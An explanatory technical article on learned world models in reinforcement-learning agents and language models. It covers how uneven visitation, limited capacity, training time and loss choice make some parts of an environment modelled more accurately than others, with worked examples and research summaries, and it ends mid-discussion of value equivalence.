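# World models in learned agents: why some parts of an environment are represented more accurately than others

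## What is a learned world model, and how can it be more accurate in one place than another?

In machine learning, a world model is whatever in a trained system predicts or represents how the system's environment is laid out and how it changes. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, connect the idea to an earlier one from the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested that people build small-scale models of reality in their minds and use them to anticipate events. The trained system is often an agent, a program that observes an environment and acts in it to collect reward. An agent with a good world model can generate imagined experience and learn from it, so it needs much less trial and error in the real environment.

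An agent learns its world model from data, and the data seldom cover the environment evenly. A delivery robot's model may be very accurate along its daily route and nearly useless in a storeroom it has entered twice. Fidelity is how closely the world model matches the real environment at a given place. Here, a "place" can be a location, a situation late in a task, a rule that seldom applies, or one object in a scene.

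### A grid with two rooms

In a simple example, an agent moves around a floor of 100 squares, 50 in room A and 50 in room B, with a door between the rooms. A state is a full description of the environment at one moment, which here is the square the agent occupies. The agent has four actions, which are steps north, south, east and west. A transition is the move from one state to the next after an action. The probability of reaching state s′ from state s by action a is written P(s′ | s, a). On this floor, a step east always takes the agent one square east, so that transition has probability 1.

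The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that it chooses each action in each state. The visitation distribution, d(s), gives the share of the training data that comes from each state. Suppose the reward is in room A, so the policy keeps the agent there 95% of the time. Then d(s) puts 95% of its weight on room A and 5% on room B, and an average square in A supplies 19 times as much data as one in B.

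Now train a model to predict the next square. Let e(s) be how often it errs in state s. The usual test score is an average over data gathered in the same way as the training data:

average error = Σ d(s) · e(s), summed over all states.

Suppose the model errs 1% of the time in room A. It has learned nothing about room B, so it guesses one of the four directions at random there and errs 75% of the time. Its average error is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 75%, or 4.7%. A second model that errs 4.7% of the time everywhere has the same average error.

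| | Error in room A | Error in room B | Average over the agent's visits | Average over all squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven model | 1% | 75% | 4.7% | 38% |
| Even model | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Both models are right about 95% of the time on the usual score, so a developer who looked only at that score would have no reason to prefer either. But if the agent runs a ten-step errand across room B and errors are independent, the even model predicts all ten steps correctly about 62% of the time, while the uneven model does so about once in a million attempts.

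A region is any set of states that researchers choose to treat together. It can be a room, such as Room B, or the set of states in which a particular rule applies, so researchers can use the same arithmetic to score a model rule by rule.

### Explicit and implicit world models

Some world models are explicit, meaning that they are separate components. An engineer builds a network that takes in the current state and an action, trains it to output the next state, and lets the agent plan with it. As Li and colleagues remark, it is clear where such a model is and how it came to be, because the designers decided both.

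Other world models are implicit, meaning they form inside a network trained only to act, or only to predict the next item in a sequence. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that learned to play *Sokoban*, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid, without any model of the game to plan with. The agent's memory cells still came to correspond to squares of the puzzle, and researchers could read facts about a square at the matching position in memory.

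When does internal structure of this kind deserve the name? Li and colleagues offer a definition, which they illustrate with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world, w, is a real living room. A camera turns it into an image, α(w). The first part of the network, f₁, turns the image into internal activity, and the second part, f₂, turns that activity into motor commands. Let φ(w) be a simplified description of the world, here the robot's position on a floor plan. The activity contains a world model if some function g recovers that description from it:

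g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

Both g and φ have to be simple. If g could be arbitrarily complex, almost any activity would count as a model of something.

Further conditions rule out trivial cases. The world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function could extract the floor-plan position directly from the camera image. It is *emergent* if the network's output does not already contain the position. This excludes cases like a network trained to report sentiment, which unsurprisingly contains information about sentiment. The world model is *causal* if the network's output depends on it, and *local* if all this holds for only some states of the world.

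This notion is narrower than the common one, since it covers the representation of states but not the effects of actions. It also concerns what is inside a system rather than how accurate the system is. A lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly without containing a model of the game, and a trained next-state predictor likewise need not contain a world model. The broader usage is more convenient for studying uneven accuracy, since a predictor that fails in room B is a problem however it works internally. But the narrower notion is still relevant here because it includes local models, which work only in some contexts. Li and colleagues suspect that these are the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems. They also expect their equations to hold only approximately in real networks, and an approximation can be close in room A and poor in room B.

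### Prediction, encoding and use

"The model of room B is bad" can mean that the predictions about room B are wrong, that the network's activity holds no information about where in the room the agent is, or that this information is present but doesn't affect what the agent does. Each meaning requires a different method of measurement.

| Sense of fidelity | What high fidelity in room B means | How to measure it place by place |
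|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The predicted next square is the real one | Error map: compare prediction and outcome at every location |
| Encoding | A simple reader can recover the agent's square from the network's activity | Probe: train the reader, then score it separately at each location |
| Use | The agent's behaviour depends on that information | Intervention: edit the activity and check whether behaviour changes to match |

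A probe is a small function, usually linear, that a researcher trains to recover a fact about the environment from a network's internal activity. In the two-room grid, a researcher could record the activity while the agent stands on known squares, train the probe on some of the recordings, and test it on the rest. The test scores for each square then give a map of how accurately the network encodes different parts of the grid.

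A probe can score well on information that the network doesn't use. Li and colleagues explain why with a hypothetical network whose activity has two parts, only one of which affects anything downstream. A probe may find a perfect floor plan in the other part. Network activity typically has thousands of dimensions, so some linear function of it will often match some fact about the world that the network never uses.

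Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found such a case in an image network that they trained to count objects with 100% accuracy. In its final layers, probes on the image patches that contained objects recovered the total count more than 90% of the time. Yet when they replaced the activity of those patches with activity from an image with a different count, the network's answer stayed the same. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but swapping the activity could flip the answer from one to two. In an earlier experiment, which *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises, Elazar and colleagues removed the information that a probe had found and measured the damage. They concluded that probe accuracy need not track importance for the task.

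To test whether a network uses what it encodes, researchers therefore have to change the encoding. In a well-known example, Kenneth Li and colleagues studied a network trained on transcripts of moves in Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers use a probe to decode the board from the network's activity, then alter the activity so that the probe decodes a board that differs at one chosen square, while leaving the transcript unchanged. If the predicted legal moves now fit the altered board, the network is using its encoded board to produce them. Because each edit changes one square, researchers can test each place separately. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, tested encoding and use in this way at individual street intersections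 in a network trained on Manhattan taxi rides.

Interventions need controls, since almost any damage to a network changes its output. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) used one in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They assigned fruit names to the squares of a small grid and gave language models a list of fruits from a random walk across it. The models then had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. Accuracy rose when the prompt also included worked examples from other fruit grids, but a probe identified which fruits were neighbours about equally well with or without the examples. The researchers then erased the few dimensions of activity that encoded the grid and, as a control, separately erased the same number of random dimensions. Erasing the grid did more harm than the random erasure, and this gap was wider when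 the prompt contained worked examples, so the examples changed how much the models used the grid, even though the models encoded it about equally well either way.

In the same experiment, the worked examples shifted the encoded grid into different directions of activity, so a probe trained with the examples present could not decode the grid when they were absent. Likewise, if a probe scores poorly in room B, the information might still be encoded there, but in directions the probe does not use.

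A language model can encode a structure and still struggle to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, introduced the task that Matsutani and colleagues extended. They call a representation *inert* if one can decode it but it plays no causal part in the response. In their tests of openly available language models, the internal activity came to mirror the layout of a four-by-four grid of words, yet accuracy on questions about one or two steps across the grid was only around 40%. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some of the models passed 75%, which suggests that they could often apply the rule but had trouble using the layout they had encoded.

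The standard for a convincing edit is higher still with an explicit world model. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires an edit to change the target information without corrupting the rest, and also to produce the intended rollout, the sequence of future states that the model predicts by using each prediction as input for the next.

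### Error maps

A researcher can make an error map without access to the network's internals. They place the system at each location, compare its predictions with what happens, and colour the location by the size of the error. They have to sample every location equally, because otherwise frequently visited locations dominate the map just as they dominate the average error.

Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, made such maps for several explicit models. One environment was a narrow corridor with a bay where one agent can pull aside to let another pass. Every cell received the same number of test transitions. Three of the models had average errors within a factor of two of one another, at 28, 33 and 17. But the ratio of error in the bay to error elsewhere was 49 for the first, 82 for the second and only 2.5 for the third, so the two-room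 problem does occur in real models. These ratios measure only how unevenly the error is spread. All three models were inaccurate on average, since an error of 1 on Ghosh's scale is already a miss of about one standard deviation. The same design can also produce a different pattern when its training data changes. The first two had ratios below one when trained on demonstrations collected under other settings.

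The way a map is made can also distort it. To sample evenly, Ghosh started the agent in each cell at zero velocity. One model, which had a running memory and had trained on agents that were almost always moving, showed high error nearly everywhere on the resulting map. Ghosh attributes this to the motionless starting states. The choice of error measure also affects the map. In a toy environment, Ghosh changed the random part of an agent's movement inside one small zone, splitting a single cluster of outcomes into separate ones while keeping the mean and variance the same. A map based on squared error did not reveal the change, but a test that compared whole distributions detected it when given enough samples.

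*Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (Lo, Roice and colleagues, 2024; first version 2022) gives an early example of an error map. In its environment, GridBall, an agent moves a ball around obstacles in a square arena, and the state is just the ball's position. Each model belongs to one subgoal, which is a small target area. From the ball's current position, the model predicts the reward the agent will collect on the way to the subgoal and the probability of getting there, both discounted for delay. It does not predict the ball's next position, and it applies only within a limited area around its subgoal.

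To check the models, the researchers ran the agent from many positions, recorded the true values and plotted the absolute errors as a heat map. The models were more accurate in open areas than near obstacles or the edge of the area they covered, and the pattern was very similar for both predicted numbers. Errors reached 20% in some parts, but planning with these models still helped the agent learn faster.

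The errors at the edge could arise because the agent saw those positions less often in training. Episodes began at random positions in the covered area and ended at the subgoal, so positions near the subgoal would recur in many episodes and those at the edge in few. The errors near obstacles may have a different cause. Two points on opposite sides of a barrier can be very close together but need routes of very different lengths, so the true values jump over a short distance. A network that has learned smooth changes elsewhere will tend to blur that jump. The heat map alone cannot prove this explanation, because the agent may also have passed near obstacles less often.

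Ghosh found a similar concentration of error in an open arena with two agents. Every model did worse when the agents were close enough to sense each other, which Ghosh attributes to movement being simple to predict when they are farther apart. A model can therefore be less accurate in a place because events there are hard to predict, as well as because the agent rarely visits it. Separating these two causes requires changing how often the agent visits a place while leaving the place unchanged.

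## Why does accuracy depend on how often a place is visited?

Developers usually train an explicit world model on one-step predictions. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines the training loss as the average squared error of these predictions over the states and actions that occurred while the agent was collecting data. The visitation distribution d(s) therefore weights errors in the training loss, as it does in the usual test score. In the two-room grid, an error in an average square of room A adds 19 times as much to the loss as the same error in an average square of room B.

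This weighting makes a model uneven only when something stops the network from reaching the lowest possible error in every square at once. Otherwise, the network would minimise the loss by reaching that error everywhere, however little weight room B had. The obstacle may be too few samples from room B, too little capacity (parameters, dimensions or memory) to represent both rooms well, or too little training time. These causes have different remedies, but you often can't tell them apart from an error map alone.

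| What is lacking | Effect at a place with 1/100 of the visits of an equally difficult one | What removes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Ten times the standard error | More data from that place |
| Capacity | Ten times the error, if error is inversely proportional to capacity | A larger model |
| Training time | A hundred times as long to learn an equally fine pattern | Longer training |

### Too few samples

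The simplest world model is a table of counts. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, the table records the next state. The estimated probability of reaching a state s′ is the number of times a led from s to s′, divided by n, the number of times the agent has taken a in s. If n is zero, Luo and colleagues' version gives every state the same probability. On the 100-square floor, each square then has an estimated probability of 1%, including those at the far end of the building.

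One try of each action would be enough on the floor as described so far, because every transition there is certain. But suppose the floor is slippery, so that a step east succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The standard error of the estimate, which is the typical size of its miss, is then

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.158 after 10 tries, 0.016 after 1,000 and 0.005 after 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many tries. An average square in room A has 19 times as much data as one in room B, so its standard errors are about 4.4 times smaller. Ten times as much data from the same policy would make the estimates for both rooms more accurate but leave that ratio unchanged. To make the estimates for the two rooms equally accurate, a developer has to send the agent into room B more often.

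Accuracy depends on how often the agent has tried each action in a square, and it may have hardly tried some actions even in a square it visits often. If the agent always walks east across a square, 10,000 visits provide no direct evidence about what happens when it steps north. A neural network can sometimes fill such gaps with what it has learned on similar squares, but a table of counts can't, because it keeps the data for each square separate.

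### From local errors to wrong values

An agent plans by comparing the rewards it expects from different policies, so an error in a transition probability matters to the extent that it changes those expectations. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved a limit on this effect, now called the simulation lemma. The lemma concerns the value of a state under a policy, V, which is the total reward the agent can expect from that state on, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If each reward is between 0 and 1, V can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is also a rough planning horizon, about 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

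Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the lemma with two error limits. One, ε_R, is the largest error in predicted reward at any state. The other, ε_T, is the largest error in the predicted distribution over next states, found by adding up the absolute differences between the real and predicted probabilities. A model that shifts 1% of the probability from the right square to a wrong one has an error of 0.02, because the 1% is missing in one place and surplus in another. If V̂ is the value that the model predicts, then for every policy and every starting state

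|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

To prove the lemma, we separate the first step from those that follow. Let X be the largest value error at any state. The first step contributes at most ε_R through the reward. It also misplaces at most ε_T/2 of the probability, and each misplaced unit can change later reward by at most γ/(1 − γ). The error remaining at the next state is discounted by γ, so it adds at most γX. Therefore X ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)) + γX, and solving for X gives the lemma. The bound multiplies reward errors by the horizon and transition errors by the horizon squared.

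With γ = 0.99, perfect reward predictions and ε_T = 0.01, the lemma allows a value error of 49.5 out of a possible 100. With ε_T = 0.1 it allows 495, which is no limit at all. Lobel and Parr explain that the recursion adds newly misplaced probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They instead tracked the overlap between the real and predicted distributions, which keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of its size at each step. This gave them a tighter limit:

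|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

The limit is about 33 in the first case above and 83 in the second. No better general limit exists, because there is an example that reaches this one. In that example, the agent really stays in a rewarding state for ever, but the model gives it a small chance at each step of slipping into a state with no reward and no way out.

Kearns and Singh also calculated how many visits a given accuracy requires. To keep the value error below ε, their proof requires every transition probability to be accurate to within an amount proportional to ε². Since sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of tries, the required number grows as 1/ε⁴, and halving ε takes 16 times as many. They call a state "known" once the agent has tried every action there often enough. Their algorithm plans with a model of the known states only and lumps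 all the others into a single state without reward. If the agent can collect nearly as much reward as possible with this uneven model, it may never model the rest of the environment.

Both versions of the lemma use a uniform error limit, which must hold at every state, so one badly modelled room can set the limit for the whole building. Suppose γ = 0.9, so that the highest possible value is 10, and there are no reward errors. In room A, the model gives the correct next square a probability of 99%, but in room B it spreads its prediction evenly over the four neighbouring squares. The transition error is 0.02 in room A and 1.5 in room B. With ε_T = 1.5, even Lobel and Parr's formula allows a value error of 8.7. But if a policy never leaves room A, only the errors there affect its predicted value, and the same formula with 0.02 gives a limit of 0.83. The uniform limit therefore doesn't show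 which policies the model can evaluate well.

Luo and colleagues also point out that the largest error over all states and actions is hard to measure in practice. Their second version of the lemma uses the average error over the training data, plus a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. The average error is thus a reasonable guide for policies that behave much as the agent did before. If a policy takes an action the agent never tried, the added term is infinite and the lemma gives no guarantee.

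### Too little capacity

Even with unlimited data, a small model may be unable to represent everything accurately. Let c(s) be the capacity the model spends on state s, and suppose the total, C, is fixed. Let k(s) be the difficulty of the state, defined so that the error there is k(s)/c(s). Twice the capacity then halves the error. The best division of capacity minimises

Σ d(s) · k(s)/c(s), subject to Σ c(s) = C.

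A little extra capacity at s reduces this sum at the rate d(s)k(s)/c(s)². If the rate were higher in one state than in another, moving capacity to the first would lower the total, so at the optimum all the rates are equal. It follows that

c(s) = C · √(d(s)k(s)) / Σ √(d(s′)k(s′)), with the last sum over all states s′.

Capacity is therefore proportional to √(dk), and the error k/c is proportional to √(k/d). A place visited 1/100 as often as an equally difficult one gets a tenth of the capacity and has ten times the error. In the two-room grid, room B gets about 19% of the capacity, although it accounts for 5% of the visits. If two places are visited equally often and one is four times as difficult, the more difficult one gets twice the capacity but still has twice the error.

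This result depends on the assumption that error equals k/c. If error fell with the square of capacity, the place with 1/100 of the visits would have about 22 times the error; if it fell with the square root, about 4.6 times. Neuroscientists reach a different exponent with a related idea, efficient coding, which holds that sensory systems devote their limited resources to common stimuli. Jeon, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference*, summarise a version that maximises the information carried by noisy signals. In that version, the smallest difference an observer can detect is inversely proportional to how common the stimulus is, so a stimulus 100 times rarer has a threshold 100 times as large.

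Under the 1/c law, every place the agent visits also gets some capacity, because the first small amount is extremely valuable anywhere. In language models, capacity can be divided much less evenly. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on a mixture of web text and invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, in varied wording. The researchers prompted the models with the start of a sentence, such as one about a person's birthplace, and checked whether they completed it correctly.

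In a model with 70 million parameters, accuracy stayed near zero as the biographies rose from 10% to 25% of the training text, and it improved steadily only above 30%. In a model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% at a share of 40%.

Gu and colleagues held the share of biographies at 20% and trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times as long, on more text of the same mixture, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Its accuracy was still near zero. When they kept the mixture fixed and increased the model's size instead, accuracy jumped from near zero to above 60% once the model passed a certain size.

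Gu and colleagues explain the jump with the same marginal reasoning as above but a different error law. The facts in the biographies are independent, so each unit of capacity used to store them lowers the loss by the same amount, which is proportional to how often each fact appears. For web text, each additional unit helps less as the model grows. The loss is therefore lowest if all the capacity goes to web text until the next unit would lower the loss more by storing biographies. If the facts appear too rarely for the model to reach that point, it stores none of them, even if it has room for the whole set of biographies.

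The theory implies that the threshold frequency falls as a power of model size. To test this, the researchers divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies. They measured an exponent of 1.15, compared with the predicted 1.28. At the measured rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are roughly 14 times as rare. For released models such as Llama-2 and Gemma-2, they used Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency. The number of page views needed for a model to learn a fact also fell roughly as a power of model size.

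Because of this threshold, removing some of the biographies can raise accuracy. The researchers kept only 56.25% of them but left the biographies' total share of the text unchanged, so the 410-million-parameter model saw each remaining one more often. Accuracy rose from near zero to 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was still near zero.

Invented biographies are an extreme case, because one person's birthplace doesn't help predict another's. The rules of an environment usually apply in many places. If room B has the same floor as room A, a network can reuse what it learned in A with little extra training, so sharp thresholds are more likely for details peculiar to room B. However, Gu and colleagues found similar jumps for a simple skill, calculating the slope between two points. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) also goes beyond memorised facts. In its experiments, tasks were inserted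 into the training text at controlled frequencies, and larger models learned the rare ones much better than smaller models did, including on examples they had not seen.

### Too little training

A network's accuracy can also be uneven when it has ample data and capacity. Networks learn by gradient descent, in which each training step changes the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Some errors shrink faster than others, so how uneven the accuracy is depends on when training stops.

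Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, studied how this speed depends on the amount of nearby data. They found that a network learns a pattern near an input x in a time of order

κᴰ/p(x).

κ is the frequency of the pattern, or how many times it rises and falls across the range of inputs. As κ increases, the pattern goes from broad and smooth to finely detailed. The density p(x) is the concentration of training examples around x. D is the number of coordinates in an input, so D = 2 for points on a circle drawn on a flat page. "Of order" means up to a constant factor.

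On the circle, a pattern with three times the frequency takes nine times as long to learn. If there is also 1/19 as much data, as in room B, it takes 171 times as long. After a fixed amount of training, the finest pattern the network has learned near a point x has a frequency proportional to √p(x), where p(x) is the density of data there. The network therefore represents a region with 1/100 as much data as another ten times more coarsely, and it learns that region's fine detail last.

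The mathematics relies on an approximation called the neural tangent kernel. In an extremely wide network, each parameter barely moves during training, so researchers can treat the influence of one training example on the prediction at any other point as a fixed number. The kernel gives this number for each pair of points. A training step corrects the prediction at x by adding up the influences of all the examples. Examples near x have the most influence, so the correction is small where there are few of them. The network is also slow to learn fine patterns, because neighbouring examples lie on opposite sides of the wave and push the prediction in opposite directions, so their influences largely cancel.

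Basri and colleagues proved only a limited case of the general formula. Their theorem covers inputs on a circle whose density is constant within each of several regions, and it gives the time until the whole pattern is learned, which depends on the sparsest region. They conjectured the formula for higher dimensions from experiments. When they trained a two-layer network on a circle with densities in the ratio 1:2:4, the learning times from the densest region to the sparsest were in the ratio 1:1.96:3.89, close to the predicted 1:2:4. The fit was looser on a sphere, where a region with a quarter of the density took 2.99 times as long to learn instead of the predicted 4. They think this may be due to how they sampled the points.

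The kernel approximation is also questionable for ordinary networks. Basri and colleagues acknowledge that critics object to its reliance on unrealistically wide networks, and that kernel models still perform somewhat worse than the networks they approximate. The fixed kernel also leaves out how a real network's internal representation changes during training. *Data Uniformity Improves Training Efficiency and More* (2025) supports part of the conclusion without this approximation. It proves that training is faster when the closest pair of data points is farther apart, as happens when data are spread more evenly.

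Longer training lets the network catch up in sparse regions, but it can also make the network fit noise in dense ones. In an example from Basri and colleagues, the network needed 40 epochs (passes through the data) to learn the broad shape in a sparse region, and by then it had fitted most of the fine detail in the dense region. If that detail had been noise, the network would have learned it too. Stopping early avoids this but leaves the sparse region only partly learned. Another option is to change the loss. In *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data*, Yu, Yang and Townsend (2022) gave examples from sparse regions more weight, roughly in inverse proportion to the density. They proved that the network then learns patterns in nearly the same order as it would from evenly spread data. With a further change to the loss, they could reverse the network's tendency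 to learn broad patterns first.

### Common features in image networks

Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, looked for an effect of frequency in three networks that others had trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They showed the networks striped patterns at different angles and measured how much each layer's activity changed when they turned the stripes slightly. This measures encoding, because a layer whose activity barely changes carries little information about the exact angle. All three networks were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical, the most common orientations in photographs.

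Benjamin and colleagues then changed how common each orientation was by rotating every photograph by 45° and training new networks from scratch. These networks were more sensitive to diagonals and less sensitive to horizontals and verticals than the original ones, but they kept part of the original preference, which the researchers traced to the rectangular grid on which such networks process images. Colour gave a cleaner test, because the grid should not favour any hue. When the researchers shifted all the hues in the photographs by 90° around the colour wheel, the network's pattern of sensitivity shifted too.

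Limited capacity seemed an unlikely explanation, since networks of this type can memorise millions of random examples. To rule it out, Benjamin and colleagues trained much simpler networks, which only multiply their input by matrices, to reproduce 32-by-32-pixel patches of photographs. Every layer was as wide as the input, so the network could in principle copy each patch perfectly and be equally sensitive to everything.

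They described the patches as mixtures of components, ordered from those that vary most across photographs to those that vary least. In a one-layer network, the strength σ with which the output reproduces a component grows as

dσ/dt = λ(1 − σ),

where λ is larger for components that vary more. Every σ eventually reaches 1, the value for a perfect copy, but at different speeds. If one component has ten times the λ of another, then by the time the network reproduces the first at 95% of full strength, it reproduces the second at only 26%. Unequal sensitivity therefore appears without any limit on capacity, and it disappears only if training continues indefinitely.

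A network might also become more sensitive to a common feature because that feature is more useful for the task. To separate the effects of frequency and usefulness, Benjamin and colleagues trained a three-layer network to sort striped images into 60 bins by angle. The most common angle appeared three times as often as the rarest. They randomly removed some of the correct labels, removing more for common angles, until the training data contained the same total information about every angle. The network still became more sensitive to the common angles. However, it did not learn a feature that carried no information about the labels, no matter how common the feature was.

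The figures for these results show single networks, not averages over repeated training runs, and the equation is exact only for the simple matrix networks. Jeon and colleagues add that sensitivity evens out once a network without a bottleneck has fully converged on the reconstruction task. This fits the explanation, since a gap caused by short training should close with longer training. But their own network, which passed images through a bottleneck of five numbers, still encoded common angles more precisely, so limited capacity can preserve a gap that longer training would otherwise remove.

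### Learning order in language models

Language models show the same order of learning. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) measured when models learned each token, a word or piece of a word, and found that they learned frequent tokens early and rare ones substantially later. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) used counts of short word sequences in the training text to predict how well models would know particular facts at each stage of training. For facts not used to fit the method, the predictions accounted for about 78% of the variation in how well models knew them. The method was less successful at predicting exactly when a model would acquire a fact, doing clearly better than a single guess for all facts in one of three models but only modestly better in the other two.

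How often a model sees something only partly determines whether it learns it. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts over intervals of 20,000 training steps and found that a model learned 8% of the facts that appeared only one to ten times in an interval, while it forgot 5.2% of those that appeared more than a thousand times. Timing also matters. *Why Larger Models Learn More* describes training runs with the same total number of task examples but different gaps between them, from one example in every batch to 100 examples in every hundredth batch. Models learned worse when the gaps were longer, which suggests that they partly forgot the task in between. An agent that visits a storeroom in bursts with long gaps between them may therefore learn less than one that spreads the same number of visits evenly through its training.

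The training algorithm also affects how far rare cases fall behind. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) compares plain gradient descent with Adam, a widely used variant that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Gradient descent made less progress on rare words than Adam did. The same gap appeared in a very simple model trained on random inputs with some labels much more common than others, so it is not specific to language. But unequal frequency alone was not enough to cause it. When the inputs had almost nothing in common, gradient descent learned rare and common labels equally fast, because training on one example hardly affected the others.

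### Countries and regions in language models

Language models also recall facts about some parts of the Earth more accurately than others, although this does not show whether they hold a map. *TiEBe* (2025) tested models on more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions and found that they tended to be more accurate for richer and more developed countries. In *CARTE* (2026), which covers France, models were more accurate about the capital region than about the others, and the ranking of regions was similar across three families of models. Some errors come from weak language skills, so *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) tested models on regional facts in both the local language and English. Models missed 13.6% of the questions in both languages, and over 30% for a few countries, which suggests missing knowledge. *NaijaFacts* (2026) found that accuracy in English was 30 percentage points lower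 for Nigeria than for the United States and Britain. But models scored 50.2% on the United States and 49.2% on Britain, even though the United States is far more prominent online, so a country's overall prominence cannot explain the Nigerian gap by itself. The frequency of the tested facts in the training text may matter more.

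## How does the training task decide which details are kept?

The visitation distribution determines how often each place contributes to the training loss, and the loss function determines which errors count there and how heavily. Two world models trained on the same recordings can therefore keep different details if one is trained to reconstruct images and the other to predict rewards.

### Reconstructing images

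Many world models learn from camera images or video-game screens. A common training method is reconstruction, in which a network compresses each image into a short list of numbers and then redraws the image from that list. The loss is usually the squared error in brightness, summed or averaged over the pixels. An object therefore affects the loss more if it fills more pixels or stands out more strongly.

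A game screen of 64 by 64 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, might show a white ball that fills 4 pixels of a black background and a wall that fills 1,000. If the network leaves out the ball, the total squared error rises by 4 × 1², or 4. If it makes the wall 0.1 too dark, the error rises by 1,000 × 0.1², or 10. A network that can get only one of them right will have a lower loss if it leaves out the ball, even though the player needs to see the ball and doesn't need the wall's exact shade.

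Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) gives an early example of such a mismatch. They trained the image network separately from the rest of the agent, so it had no information about the task. In an environment based on the shooting game *Doom*, it reproduced unimportant details of the brick pattern on the side walls. In a car-racing game, it failed to reproduce road tiles that mattered for driving. Because these were two different environments, the example doesn't show that reproducing the bricks caused a network to omit the tiles.

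*Policy-shaped prediction* (Hutson, Kauvar and Haber, 2024) set up that competition within a single scene. A simulated cheetah had to run in front of a background of randomly coloured squares. The time elapsed and the agent's last action determined which of 2,500 backgrounds appeared, so the background was entirely predictable, though it was useless for running. DreamerV3, a leading agent that learns its world model partly by reconstruction, reproduced the background accurately but blurred the cheetah or painted background over it, especially where the outcome of a movement was uncertain. Its average score fell from 521 on the plain version of the task to 158.

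The cheetah was always in the scene, so a lack of visits can't explain why the model failed to keep it. The score of a comparison agent, which had no explicit world model and trained its image network as part of the policy, fell only from 736 to 565. Backgrounds that the model could not learn to predict also did less harm, because storing them would not have lowered the loss and so they took up less of the model's capacity.

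Averaging errors over pixels adds to the problem. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) point out in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* that a network can get a good average by modelling only the easy parts of an image. In their experiments, they added a penalty for the worst pixel so that the network could not ignore the hard parts.

### Predicting only reward, value and policy

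*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which does not use reconstruction. MuZero's model has three parts. The first turns recent screens or board positions into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and an action, and outputs the predicted reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and outputs a policy, which gives the moves worth considering, and the state's value. MuZero chooses a move by searching through possible sequences of actions in this model, without predicting images.

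For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its first position, and rolls the model forward five steps using the actions that the agent really took. The loss is

Σ (reward error + value error + policy error), summed over the steps, plus a small penalty on large parameters.

The reward target is the reward the agent received. The value target comes from the final result in board games, and in Atari games from the next several rewards plus an estimate of what follows. The policy target is the choice of moves produced by MuZero's search. The loss does not require the hidden state to match the real state or to contain enough information to redraw the screen. The ball's four pixels therefore matter only to the extent that the ball affects the score, and the network can drop the shade of the wall without increasing the loss.

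With this objective, MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. In Go, its learned model worked as well as a perfect one even when MuZero searched for 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. A model can therefore support superhuman play without being trained to predict what the board will look like.

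### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made precise what such a model has to get right. Many planning methods repeatedly apply a one-step calculation called a Bellman update. Given a policy π and an estimate v of the value of each state, the update for a state s is

T_π v(s) = the expected value of r(s, a) + γ · v(s′).

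Here r(s, a) is the reward for the action that π chooses, and γ is the discount factor. A planning agent takes r and the probabilities of the next state s′ from its model. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if they give the same update in every state, for every π in Π and every v in V.

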